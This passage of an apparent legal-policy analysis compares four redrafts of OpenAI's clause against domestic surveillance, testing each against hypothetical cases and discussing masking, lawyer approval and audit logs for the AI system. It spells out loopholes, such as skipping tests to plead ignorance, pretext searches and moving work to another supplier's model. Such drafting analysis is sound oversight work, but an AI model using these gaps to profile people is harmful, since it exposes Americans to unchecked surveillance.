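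Bills on the intelligence agencies themselves mostly add procedures. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a review of how the agencies use AI to support targeting. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes defense-bill sections that make agency heads track their AI systems' safety, fairness and lawfulness, and calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the 2024 guidance. An agency could comply fully with such provisions and still produce all forty profiles.

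### Four redrafts of OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's published clause provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The four drafts below replace that sentence. In each draft, "profile" means a record of one person's messages, contacts, movements or associations that would let a reader identify them.

1. **Knowledge rule.** *The Department shall not use the AI system if the user, or an official who approved the use, knows that it will produce profiles of U.S. persons. It is enough to know that some of the people profiled will be U.S. persons, without knowing which.*
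2. **Conduct rule.** *The AI system shall not search stored messages with a U.S. person's identifier, whoever or whatever selects it. It shall not trace a device inside the United States through commercially acquired data.*
3. **Effect rule with a threshold.** *The Department breaches this agreement if its use of the AI system produces profiles of more than 500 U.S. persons in any twelve months, counting all users together and whatever anyone intended.*
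4. **Mixed rule.** *The AI system shall mask U.S. persons in everything it produces. It shall not unmask them, search by their identifiers or trace devices inside the United States until a Department lawyer approves on specific facts about the person concerned. It shall log every search, source and output, including steps it chose itself. Within thirty days, the Department shall delete any profile of a U.S. person that no lawyer has approved, with all copies and index entries.*

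| Draft | A: contact map | B: port data | C: pretext | Legitimate work it blocks | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, if the analyst was practically certain that some contacts were American | Yes, if someone responsible knew what the software would reveal | Yes | Profiling the contacts of almost any foreigner who deals with Americans | Earlier maps, test results, staff messages |
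| Conduct | Only further searches about the American contacts | Yes | No, if the analyst searches only for the client | Searching for a hacked American company in order to warn it | Search logs and lists of data sources |
| Effect, above 500 | Not from one map | Yes, if it profiles more than 500 Americans | No | Any further named profiles once the total reaches 500 | A count, or an estimate clearly above 500 |
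| Mixed | Names and further searches, but not the map | Yes, without approval | Partly | Little outright, but approvals cause delay | An unapproved name or search, a gap in the log, an overdue profile |

The second sentence of the knowledge rule closes a gap that the NSA benefited from in 2011, when it knew that it was collecting domestic messages but not which ones. In case B, a vendor's description of its file as global would be good evidence of knowledge. But the draft discourages testing. An agency that tests its software learns how many Americans the software will profile and can then no longer use it, while an agency that tests nothing can plead ignorance. Adding the *Model Penal Code*'s rule on deliberate ignorance would help only where officials already suspected what testing would show. The draft also blocks so much foreign intelligence work that the Pentagon would be unlikely to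 sign it.

The conduct rule is the easiest to build into software. The port study could continue, because the system could follow phones abroad and stop tracking them at the US border. But the rule would still permit the forty profiles if the agent wrote them using only the broker's own mailbox, and it would leave the lawyer's messages in the client's mailbox unprotected. An exception for consent or threats to life would allow many of the warnings to hacked companies, though there would be some argument about what counts as a threat.

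Under the effect rule, twelve maps like the one in case A would produce 480 profiles, and the thirteenth would put the department in breach. The department could most easily keep working by masking the names, since an entry that identifies nobody is not a profile. It would have a strong reason to protect Americans, even though the contract wouldn't specify how. However, the rule doesn't protect the lawyer in case C unless the drafter adds the EU's distinction and applies the threshold only to unintended results.

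A limit in OpenAI's contract also would not cover profiles made with other suppliers' systems. If the department reached 480 profiles with OpenAI's system, it could make the next thousand with another company's model. Only Congress or the department itself could set a limit across suppliers. A breach could also be hard to prove near the threshold. An estimate of 520 with a margin of 60 either way would not be proof, so the contract should require a full count once the estimate reaches, say, 400.

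The mixed rule lets the analyst in case A keep the map, with labels in place of the American names. The delay depends on how often analysts ask for a name. Suppose ten thousand analysts each map one mailbox a month, each mailbox has forty American contacts, and analysts ask to identify 5% of them. That makes 20,000 requests a month. If a lawyer spends fifteen minutes on each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or the full-time work of about thirty lawyers. That expense is significant but not excessive for an organization with ten thousand analysts using the system. A hurried lawyer might approve almost everything, so an auditor should also check how many requests the lawyers refuse.

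Masking gives the lawyer little protection in case C because the analyst already knows who the lawyer is and could recognize "U.S. contact 1" from the client's emails. The log could still record thirty queries about that contact and very few about anyone else. That would be useful evidence of a pretext, but it would not prove a breach of the mixed rule if the analyst never asked for the name. The drafter should therefore keep OpenAI's original sentence alongside the new ones, because the original covers deliberate surveillance of one person.

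The log also creates a risk, because it would be a complete record of every American whose details the system handled, and someone could use it to look those people up. The contract would have to give access only to auditors, not to analysts or the AI system's own searches.
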